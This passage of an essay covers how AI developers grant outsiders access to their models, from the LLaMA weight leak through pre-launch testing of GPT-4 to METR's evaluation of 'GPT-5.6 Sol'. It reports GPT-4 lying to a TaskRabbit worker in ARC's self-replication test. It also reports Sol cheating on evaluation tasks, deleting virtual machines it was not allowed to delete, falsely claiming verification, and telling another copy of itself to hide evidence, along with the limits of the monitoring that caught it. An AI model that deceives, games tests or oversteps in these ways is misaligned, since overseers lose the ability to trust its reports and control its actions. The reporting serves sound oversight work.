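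On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to stop the files from spreading. They also asked whether Meta had considered an API, or a sandbox in which researchers would run the model under Meta's control. They argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated", but conceded that a full copy of the model allows research that closed systems do not.

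Their evidence of actual misuse was thin. It included people using LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also complained that LLaMA would write a message posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. This criticism is a little unfair to a research model, because researchers often need a model without refusals, but anyone with the torrent now had a model that would write such messages.

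### Lending a model and handing over a copy

A developer can cancel an API key that a customer has given away, but it can't recall or repair a copy of the weights. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that people usually gain from updating ordinary software, whereas a safety update to a model often removes an ability. Users who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version. They may also be able to remove safeguards that come with the files. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting one line of code.

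Vetting lowers the chance that any one recipient will leak the file, but the developer needs every recipient to keep it safe. If each of n recipients has an independent chance p of leaking it, whether on purpose or through poor security, the chance that it stays private is

(1 − p)^n.

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the file, then with four recipients, the number of partners OpenAI named for GPT-2, the file has about a 96% chance of staying private. With 500 recipients, that chance falls to 0.7%. To keep the risk of a leak below 5% with 500 recipients, the developer would have to reduce each person's risk to about 1 in 10,000. These figures are illustrative, and real risks are not independent, but it is hard to imagine an application form that selects people that reliably. A programme large enough to serve academic research is therefore very likely to leak.

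Copying a model also takes far less time and hardware than training it. Touvron and colleagues needed about 21 days on 2,048 processors to train the largest LLaMA. Its weights take up about 130 gigabytes, which someone with a 100-megabit connection can download in about three hours.

### What outsiders built

LLaMA could continue a text but was not trained to follow instructions. Willison called this its biggest weakness in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. On 13 March, ten days after the leak, a Stanford team announced a version that could follow instructions (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*). The team started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a descendant of GPT-3, produce 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on these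 examples, which took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

Five of the students who built Alpaca compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small and the judges had helped build the model, but the result suggested that a university group with a good base model and $600 could come close to matching a commercial product on everyday requests.

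OpenAI had kept the weights of text-davinci-003 private, but its outputs were enough to train another model to reproduce much of its behaviour. API access therefore also gives away part of what a model can do, although far less than a copy of the weights does.

Willison reported that by 14 March LLaMA was running on an old Pixel 5 phone at one token per second. In April, volunteers in the OpenAssistant project released a version with about 30 billion parameters, which they had trained on conversations people wrote for the purpose. Most people still couldn't run the largest model because they didn't own the hardware, as the researcher Stella Biderman noted in Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

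### Did gated access fail?

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all", with the model still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". The licence similarly restricted legitimate researchers but gave people who planned to run scams no reason to obey it. The Stanford team followed its terms, banned commercial use of Alpaca, and asked Meta for guidance before publishing any weights.

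Jack Clark, by then a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried more about later models. He wrote that nobody fully knew what such models could do, so each one that was widely distributed gave people another chance to find a dangerous ability.

Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, argued in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* that LLaMA was not an unacceptable risk because it was smaller and less capable than the best closed models. He also thought withholding it would have made little difference, since a research institute backed by the UAE government had since released Falcon, which he considered better. But Falcon came out after LLaMA, so its release is not evidence of what would have been available in March.

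There was also a strong case that researchers needed a model like this. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) counted 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, only one of which academic institutions had built on their own. Academics do study the models that companies release. By 2021, three years after Google published its language model BERT, 65 papers at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference had studied or experimented with BERT models, about 3% of the total. Taori and colleagues also intended Alpaca for academic research. They accepted that their recipe would help people with bad intentions, but expected it to help academic researchers more.

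Some of the resulting research helped both attackers and defenders. Work on Vicuna-7B (a descendant of LLaMA) and Meta's later Llama 2 produced gibberish prompts that also bypassed safeguards in closed models such as GPT-4, revealing a serious weakness to both developers and the public.

Much of this benefit came from sharing the weights at all, and approved researchers didn't need the leak to get them. The leak gave the weights to people Meta had not approved, including hobbyists, students and people it would have turned down. This is strong evidence that gated downloads can't contain a popular model, but much weaker evidence about whether the spread of LLaMA did serious harm, and the senators had little evidence that it did. A developer should send weights to a large group only if it could accept their becoming public.

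### Meta's policy since the leak

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 for general download, including for most commercial uses. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users could not use it commercially, and nobody could use its outputs to train other large language models. These restrictions seem more useful for limiting competition than for preventing criminal use. Meta called the model open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of that term, objected.

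Meta later kept its leading models closed until 15 October 2026, when it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) treated this as a change of direction. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. It runs on two Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

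Anyone can download the model, subject to a licence. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) explains that products using the model must display "Built with Muse", users must follow a list of acceptable uses, and companies earning more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement. Lambert expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

A few days earlier, Meta had introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). In 2026, Meta therefore chooses which models to publish but no longer vets the people who download them.

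Before publishing Muse Spark Open, Meta gave it extra safety training and checked it against the company's thresholds for severe risks. The training should help against casual misuse, but a small amount of fine-tuning can undo safety training, so the more important question is what the model can do without it. Manning's argument about alternatives has also become stronger. Lambert places Muse Spark Open behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which were already out, so withholding it would not have kept the most capable open models from anyone.

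### Alternatives to publishing the weights

Shortly after the release of Llama 2, Seger and colleagues wrote that they expected some future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, though they didn't claim this of any existing model. They proposed ways to get many of the benefits of open release at lower risk, and developers have tried several of them.

| Proposal | How it would work | What developers have tried |
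|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Offer larger versions through an API one at a time, and study their use before each step | OpenAI staged GPT-2 in 2019, but by publishing weights |
| Research API | Let trusted researchers fine-tune and examine a model on the developer's computers | Partly: customers can fine-tune some closed models, but work on internals remains rare |
| Outside audits | Give independent testers deeper access before release | Yes, from GPT-4 in 2023 to embedded evaluators in 2026 |
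| Safety bounties | Pay members of the public who report new failures | OpenAI ran a trial for ChatGPT |
| Know-your-customer checks | Vet recipients and keep records of them | Yes, for some restricted models that developers host |
| Independent access body | Let a body with several kinds of members decide which researchers get in | No leading developer has handed over this decision |

The bounty trial drew more than 1,500 submissions for $20,000 in API credits. OpenAI found few problems that its own testers had missed, though it learned which attack methods were most common.

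Seger and colleagues also kept gated downloads on their list, even though they warned that weights would leak frequently. They suggested sending weights only to researchers whose work requires them, and marking each copy with a unique fingerprint. Limiting the number of recipients would reduce the risk of a leak. A fingerprint might also deter a careless or disloyal researcher by showing whose copy had leaked, but it could not undo the leak.

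The other proposals avoid handing over a copy of the model, but most let the developer decide who studies it. Seger and colleagues warned of "independence by permissions", where outsiders do good work but the developer determines what they can work on by choosing what access to give them. Developers might also choose friendly auditors, or favour researchers whose projects suit their business. An independent access body was meant to prevent this, and Seger and colleagues suggested that the UK government's new Frontier AI Taskforce could take on the role.

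## GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol: outside tests before launch

Eighteen days after Meta announced LLaMA, OpenAI launched GPT-4 and gave nobody a copy of the weights. It also published much less about the model than it had about GPT-3. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. But OpenAI wrote that it was "committed to independent auditing" and planned to show more technical details to outsiders who could advise it on how much to publish.

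Some outsiders used GPT-4 for months before its launch on 14 March 2023. OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, according to the company's *GPT-4 System Card*, a long account of the model's risks. In the seven months between, OpenAI gave access to businesses that wanted to build products and to experts who would look for faults. Anthropic launched its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4, after a few months of trials with businesses it had chosen.

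### The businesses that went first

Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons, first saw GPT-4 in September 2022. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had approached it because they wanted their model to pass standard school exams and were looking for a few partners with socially useful projects, according to Gizmodo's *Khan Academy Head Wants AI to Assist Kids*. DiCerbo's *AI and Education* reports that by December the nonprofit's staff were building prototypes and red teaming the model with OpenAI. This work led to Khanmigo, a tutor for students and assistant for teachers, which began as a limited pilot on the day GPT-4 came out.

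Early access helped both OpenAI and Khan Academy, an education charity. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, told Fortune (2023) that he realised on the first weekend that students could use the model to cheat, so his staff had about six months to build safeguards before any student used it. While trying to teach with the model, they also noticed that it was bad at maths. They told OpenAI, whose developers found badly labelled maths in the training data and fixed the problem.

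The language app Duolingo also started work in September 2022, and by March it had two GPT-4 features to sell in a new subscription tier, a conversation partner and a tool that explained the grammar behind a learner's mistakes. At the payments company Stripe, 100 employees set aside their normal work in early 2023 to look for uses for GPT-4. They listed 50 and judged 15 prototypes strong enough to consider adding to the product, according to OpenAI's *Stripe* (2023). One prototype read customers' websites and summarised what each business did. When staff checked the summaries by hand, they found cases where the model was right and the human reviewers were wrong. Stripe was also a supplier to OpenAI, which used it to collect payments for ChatGPT.

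Early access was worth money partly because competitors didn't have it. Morgan Stanley advertised that it was the only strategic client in wealth management with early access to OpenAI's new products. It used them to build a tool that helps financial advisers search its research library. One of its executives told Financial Advisor that the bank had "a year's head start" and that, when something went wrong, it could phone the people who had created the technology.

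Iceland's government wanted GPT-4 to handle Icelandic better, since the model made grammatical errors and got cultural facts wrong. A local company, Miðeind, assembled 40 volunteers who chose among four answers to each prompt, and OpenAI could then use their choices to train the model. The volunteers were improving OpenAI's product, though this may have been the best arrangement available for a small language. Fortune (2023) reported that only one partner, Be My Eyes, an app that helps blind people, got the version of GPT-4 that could interpret images.

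Microsoft gave GPT-4 its largest audience before launch. In March, it confirmed that its new Bing chatbot had been running an early version of the model for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). Fortune also mentions chatbots from that period that insisted on falsehoods or tried to seduce users into leaving their spouses. When OpenAI ran its internal adversarial test of the launch version on 10 March, Bing's preview users had been talking to an earlier version for about a month. Other businesses had to join a waiting list.

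Anthropic had a similar group of partners. *Introducing Claude* (2023) names Notion, which put Claude into its writing assistant; Quora, which offered it in a chat app; and DuckDuckGo, which used it to answer searches from Wikipedia. Juni Learning built a tutor with Claude, and Robin AI used it to suggest changes to contracts. Anthropic wrote that these trials let it "carefully test out our systems in the wild". The announcement quotes a lot of praise from the partners but describes no faults they found, so it is hard to know what Anthropic learned about safety from the testing.

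### More than 50 experts looking for faults

In August 2022, OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 for dangers such as helping someone make a weapon. A business like Duolingo had no reason to test for this, because its customers were unlikely to ask for such help. OpenAI eventually engaged more than 50 experts, in fields including biological and nuclear risk, chemistry, computer security, disinformation, law and healthcare. The experts worked with several early versions, including one with very few safeguards and later ones with safeguards still under development.

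The weapons experts found that GPT-4 could shorten research by producing public but hard-to-find information in terms a non-expert could follow. It was most useful to people without scientific training. But its answers were often too vague to use, and the longer ones were more likely to contain mistakes. The security experts found that the model could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them.

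One chemist gave GPT-4 tools to search the literature, look up molecules in a database, plan chemical syntheses and check what suppliers sell. The model used them to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The chemist ordered one, and it arrived at the chemist's home even though the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory address. The compound was harmless, but the same steps might work for a dangerous one. A tester who only asked the model questions would have missed this risk.

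In response to these findings, OpenAI collected extra data to train GPT-4 to refuse requests about synthesising dangerous chemicals. It also used the experts' prompts in its refusal training. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-4 complied with forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The experts' work explains only part of that drop, since OpenAI also used other data and methods. Even so, the link between outsiders' findings and the developer's changes is much clearer here than it was for GPT-2.

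OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts had skewed the results. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and a background in universities or industry, so they probably focused on risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. For GPT-4o the following year, the company recruited more than 100 testers from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages.

OpenAI also asked a group of forecasters with good track records how the launch would affect competition between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months or announcing the launch more quietly would reduce the pressure to race. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly for this reason, and did not wait another six. The choice was defensible, since rivals might not have waited either. It also shows that outside opinions have little weight when the developer alone sets the launch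 date.

### What the Alignment Research Center could not test

OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC was to test whether the model could survive on its own by getting money and computing power, copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

A language model on its own only produces text, so ARC built a simple program that ran any code the model wrote, showed it the result and prompted it for the next step, then repeated the cycle. The model could also reason in writing and hand subtasks to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account for a language model API, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. The component tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open language model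 on a new server and hiding its traces on the current one.

In the best-known of these tasks, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

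GPT-4 failed the test, though the anecdote became better known than the result. The model could lie when a task called for it, but it could not combine the steps into a working plan for survival. OpenAI concluded that it was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own.

That conclusion left much uncertain, because ARC never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could take in more text at once. The extra room for text matters a great deal for a program like ARC's, because every command and every result uses up some of it. The launch version could hold 8,192 tokens, perhaps a dozen pages, and OpenAI was already offering some customers a version that could hold four times as much. ARC also could not fine-tune the model on the tasks, which might have made it more competent at them. The system card acknowledges that ARC would need both the final version and its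 own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the launched model.

So OpenAI based its release of GPT-4 on an extrapolation from weaker versions. Duolingo, a language app and one of OpenAI's business customers, described its project with OpenAI as "training the model for Duolingo's special use case". If this meant fine-tuning rather than careful instructions, Duolingo had a form of access that the people testing for autonomous replication did not.

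OpenAI later partly solved the problem of fine-tuning. Before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it needed to know how dangerous further training could make them. Few outsiders had the equipment for an experiment of that size. OpenAI says it therefore did the fine-tuning itself and spent several weeks showing outside assessors its methods and results. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such reviewers can catch a badly designed experiment, but they depend on the developer to run it properly and show them everything that matters.

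### How many days testers get

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 early enough to give them months, at least in principle. Later tests were much shorter. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The table gives some of these periods, with weekday counts added. SecureBio tests models for biological risks, and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body.

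| Model | Launch | Tester | Disclosed period | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | About 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before launch, three weeks of work | 20 of access, about 15 of work |
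| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | About 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |

Two documents from 2025 give a standard for comparison. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, uses the same number but says only that this much time is "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

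METR's test of GPT-5 is the only one in the table that comes close to 20 weekdays. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI launched the model on 7 August, so METR had exactly 20 weekdays if it kept its access until launch, which is unclear. It delivered preliminary results on 1 August, after 17 weekdays. The tests before July 2025 predate the code, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was arguably not novel enough for AEF-1's wording to apply. The disclosed periods of three and six days in 2026 are harder to excuse, because both documents were available by then.

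These figures are subject to selection bias, because many developers never say how long testers had. The time available for testing can also be shorter than the access period. A tester who gets a model a week before launch may need two days to connect it to the test software, and may have to stop early so that the developer can include the results in its launch documents. Some testing continues after launch, though. OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-4o worked from early March to late June 2024, and the model came out on 13 May.

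Apollo Research had little time to test Claude Opus 4.6 before its launch on 5 February 2026. It received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. It expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and gave no formal assessment of the model. That was more honest than a hurried verdict, but the short testing period left the public without Apollo's assessment.

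### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new OpenAI models, with much better access than ARC had in 2023. METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version without safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. It also received a setup guide for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's internal practices, which METR had written for an earlier pilot with four companies. ARC had lacked both the final checkpoint and fine-tuning, and METR does not list fine-tuning among the things it received.

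METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon. It has a set of software tasks and an estimate of how long each one takes a skilled person. It runs the model on them and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A time horizon of ten hours therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours, not that the model works for ten hours.

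The curve's accuracy depends on the record of successes and failures it is based on. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the secret tests used for grading. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

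All three obvious ways to score such a run have problems. METR normally counts it as a failure, but the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the run avoids both mistakes but loses data, and the loss is not random if models cheat more on the tasks they find hardest.

How evaluators count cheating can change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the six runs are excluded, which leaves only four tasks. The estimated time horizon could therefore be below, above or right at the length of these tasks.

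Sol's actual results were worse than that.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Run discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Assuming a 40-hour week, the estimates range from a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks, a factor of at least 24. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. Even the lowest estimate could be too high, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success. METR also thinks that the instructions it gives a model can affect how often the model cheats, so Sol's cheating rate may change with different instructions.

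METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it.

That conclusion is probably right. Irregular, a security company that also tested Sol before launch, found it about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5 or slightly better, which is consistent with a modest advance. But METR's measurement had failed where it mattered most, and part of what replaced it came from the company whose model METR was evaluating.

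### Is it good news that METR caught it?

Sol also misbehaved outside METR's tests. OpenAI's system card describes a case in which a user allowed Sol to delete three specific virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it deleted three others without asking. In another case, it falsely claimed in a research draft to have verified an equation. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, reads the card's figures as showing that the model circumvented restrictions in about 1 in 400 agentic coding tasks, severely enough that a reasonable user would strongly object.

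METR found this partly reassuring. OpenAI had noticed the incidents by monitoring its own staff's use of the model, and told METR about them. It had also avoided training Sol on its chain of thought. Such training might have taught the model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. METR reasoned that if these methods catch cheating and concealment, they would probably also catch worse behavior, such as a systematic attempt to gain power.

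thezvi called this spin, while accepting that METR had a valid point. Sol's cheating was blatant, and it cheated even when it was likely to be caught. Some of the incidents that OpenAI reported involved Sol telling another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A more capable model might succeed.

The criticism seems fair. At a rate of 1 in 400, about 1,200 runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour. Catching something that common and clumsy shows that the monitoring has some use, but it is weak evidence about whether it would catch rare behaviour that a model is good at hiding. Nobody knows how many incidents OpenAI's monitors missed.

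METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Apollo Research faced the same ambiguity with Sol. In 16% of samples, Sol wrote that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Sol may have been less aware of the tests, or it may have mentioned that awareness less often. METR believes that ordinary tests before launch cannot settle such questions, which require deep access to a company's internal systems.

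### OpenAI's right to approve the post

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that this review would check only for confidential information and intellectual property. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, and that it could freely publish anything based only on information that is now public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

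OpenAI had said in November 2025 that assessors need confidential information to do good work, and that non-disclosure agreements make it possible to share it. OpenAI reviews their publications to protect that information and to check the facts. METR itself considers it very reasonable for a developer to check that an outside report doesn't reveal the developer's secrets.

These reasons justify a right to remove secrets and correct errors, but not a right to block a conclusion. OpenAI's contract excerpts don't clearly distinguish the two. Most confidentiality duties end after two years, except those for trade secrets, but by then the model is likely to be obsolete.

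The arrangement also, perversely, gives OpenAI the most control over findings that outsiders could not have reached without its help. A tester who uses only the public model can publish whatever it likes. But the more a developer reveals, through a version without safeguards, raw reasoning or reports of internal incidents, the more of its conclusions the tester needs permission to publish.

There is no sign that OpenAI abused this power with Sol. The post reported a record rate of cheating and listed attempts at concealment, which a company that wanted only flattering coverage would have wanted to cut. But readers see only the posts that OpenAI approved, so they can't tell how many it would have blocked, or whether a tester softened a sentence in advance to be invited to test the next model. An informal understanding depends on goodwill, which is most likely to fail when a finding threatens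 a launch.

The system cards are more clearly OpenAI's own documents. In its 2025 survey answers to the Future of Life Institute about o3, the company said it had the final say over what goes into them, although it shows testers any summary of their work before release. In the same survey, xAI reported commissioning no outside tests of its model before release. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported more than three weeks of access with no limits on use, but preferred not to name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot check this with them.

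## Access programmes for academics and independent researchers

METR and Apollo Research could negotiate with OpenAI over what they would receive. Most researchers fill in an application form instead, and successful applicants usually get a discount. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all give researchers credits for publicly available models. Researchers rarely get a model or feature that the public can't use, and when they do, it is mostly through a special invitation, a contract or someone they know at the company.

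### Credits for public models

OpenAI reopened its Researcher Access Program in February 2025 after making changes, and was still taking applications in August 2026. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a similar programme, and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* describes one for academics. Google's documentation still listed its programme in June 2026, according to a copy kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026).

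| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | Up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year | $1,000 in API credits, more in rare cases | API credits and higher rate limits, amount not stated |
| Subjects | Responsible deployment, risks and effects on society | AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Any science, with a particular interest in areas such as evaluation and robotics |
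| Applicants | People at universities and research organisations, and nonprofits that do research | Researchers on those topics in countries where Claude is available | Faculty, staff and doctoral students |
| Review | Every three months | First Monday of each month | Monthly |

How much research $1,000 pays for depends on the experiment. At $15 per million output tokens, the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it buys about 67 million tokens. Ignoring the cost of input, that is enough for about 67,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, or about 670 long tasks of 100,000 tokens each. If a model misbehaves in one long task out of 10,000, a researcher who runs 670 of them has about a 6% chance of seeing it.

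The credits also give researchers only the access that other customers have. OpenAI lists interpretability among its areas of interest and asks how models work "mechanistically", but researchers can't read a model's activations through the public API. Google's customers can at least fine-tune some models and see output probabilities.

Applicants learn little about how the companies choose whom to accept. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, doesn't reply to those it rejects, and reserves the right to reject anyone for any reason. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* explains that staff check whether a proposal fits the programme's priorities and whether the applicant and institution are genuine. Google grants and removes access at its discretion. An applicant wrote in *How Can I Follow Up on a Gemini Academic Program Application?*, a post on Google's forum,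 that they found no way to check their application or contact the team.

OpenAI and Anthropic hold funded researchers to the ordinary usage rules. As with GPT-3, those rules can forbid requests that a safety test requires. OpenAI tells researchers who think it suspended them by mistake to appeal through its help centre. Anthropic's enforcement staff act once an organisation's prompts break the rules often enough. Anthropic can exempt a researcher who already works closely with one of its employees. It sends others who study ways around safeguards to its bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws.

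Scientists who use AI for other research can get much more support. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, fifty times the standard safety grant. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would give 100,000 academics free access to its leading public models through 2027. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits the initial programme to selected universities with high research activity. Each participant gets a year of access roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month subscription, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). Axios points out that the programme doesn't help people who study AI itself and want training data and model weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic withhold, citing the risk of misuse.

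### Access the public did not have

In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety and security researchers to apply for early access to its next models. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* suggested that researchers build new evaluations or make controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model might cause serious harm, preferably in ways that widely used models could not. The offer supplemented OpenAI's formal safety testing. The single call for applications closed on 10 January 2025, whereas the credit programmes take applications all year.

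OpenAI also keeps a network of outside red teamers, whom it selects by application. It chooses which members to engage for each job, and some may work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

Anthropic reserves its non-public models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", which are separate from its credit programme. The Anthropic Fellows Program funds four months of safety research and provides mentors from the company, but fellows mainly use open models and public APIs. More than 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers, so useful safety research doesn't always need special access.

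### Bans, lawsuits and a safe harbour

Researchers can buy access without joining a programme, but a company may suspend their accounts because of what they test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its model could reproduce copyrighted images, costing the artist hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions.

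Longpre and colleagues argued that the threat of a ban does harm even if companies rarely ban anyone. Researchers also need their accounts for other work, so they may choose a safer topic, copy work that others have done without being punished, or share a finding only with friends. Longpre and colleagues drew this evidence from informal conversations among themselves and with their peers. It can't show how common the problem was, and it leaves out people who gave up before starting.

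The legal risk is harder to judge. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. The paper's examples of legal action came mainly from computer security and copyright disputes. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) note in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* that the US Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2021. Someone who is allowed to use a database doesn't break that law by using it for an improper purpose. Getting a model to produce forbidden text through an ordinary account is therefore arguably only a breach of the company's terms, but no one could be sure.

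Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. The developer could not be the sole judge of good faith, whereas Meta and Anthropic were the sole judges under their policies at the time. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

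A developer gives up little by making the legal promise, because anyone who claims its protection has to show afterwards that they followed the rules. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a safety researcher and a criminal may send the same prompt, and the developer has to decide what to do before it knows who sent it.

Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance and issue them with traceable API keys. Each institution would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Under the proposal, developers would no longer choose the researchers, though they could still favour friendly institutions and exclude critical ones. Developers unwilling to give up that choice could set clear admission criteria and let independent reviewers hear appeals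 after a suspension.

Suspending the bans also had a small precedent. For a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied interfaces that would not ban people for inappropriate prompts. The participants worked on secure laptops, so the event was much easier to control than research done from a university office.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). OpenAI had already responded to an early draft of the safe harbour paper by extending its legal protection to "academic model safety research", although the scope remained unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protections.

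In January 2026, the bug bounty company HackerOne introduced a standard industry-wide promise to protect AI researchers. Organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if others sue them over authorised work. HackerOne (2026) lists Anthropic as a customer, but that does not mean Anthropic has adopted the promise. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over their own programmes. Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish flaws but asks to coordinate the timing. *Frontier AI Auditing* was still recommending both kinds of safe harbour that month, and noted that developers could promise most of this by contract without waiting for a law.

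### The 2024 mapping, two years later

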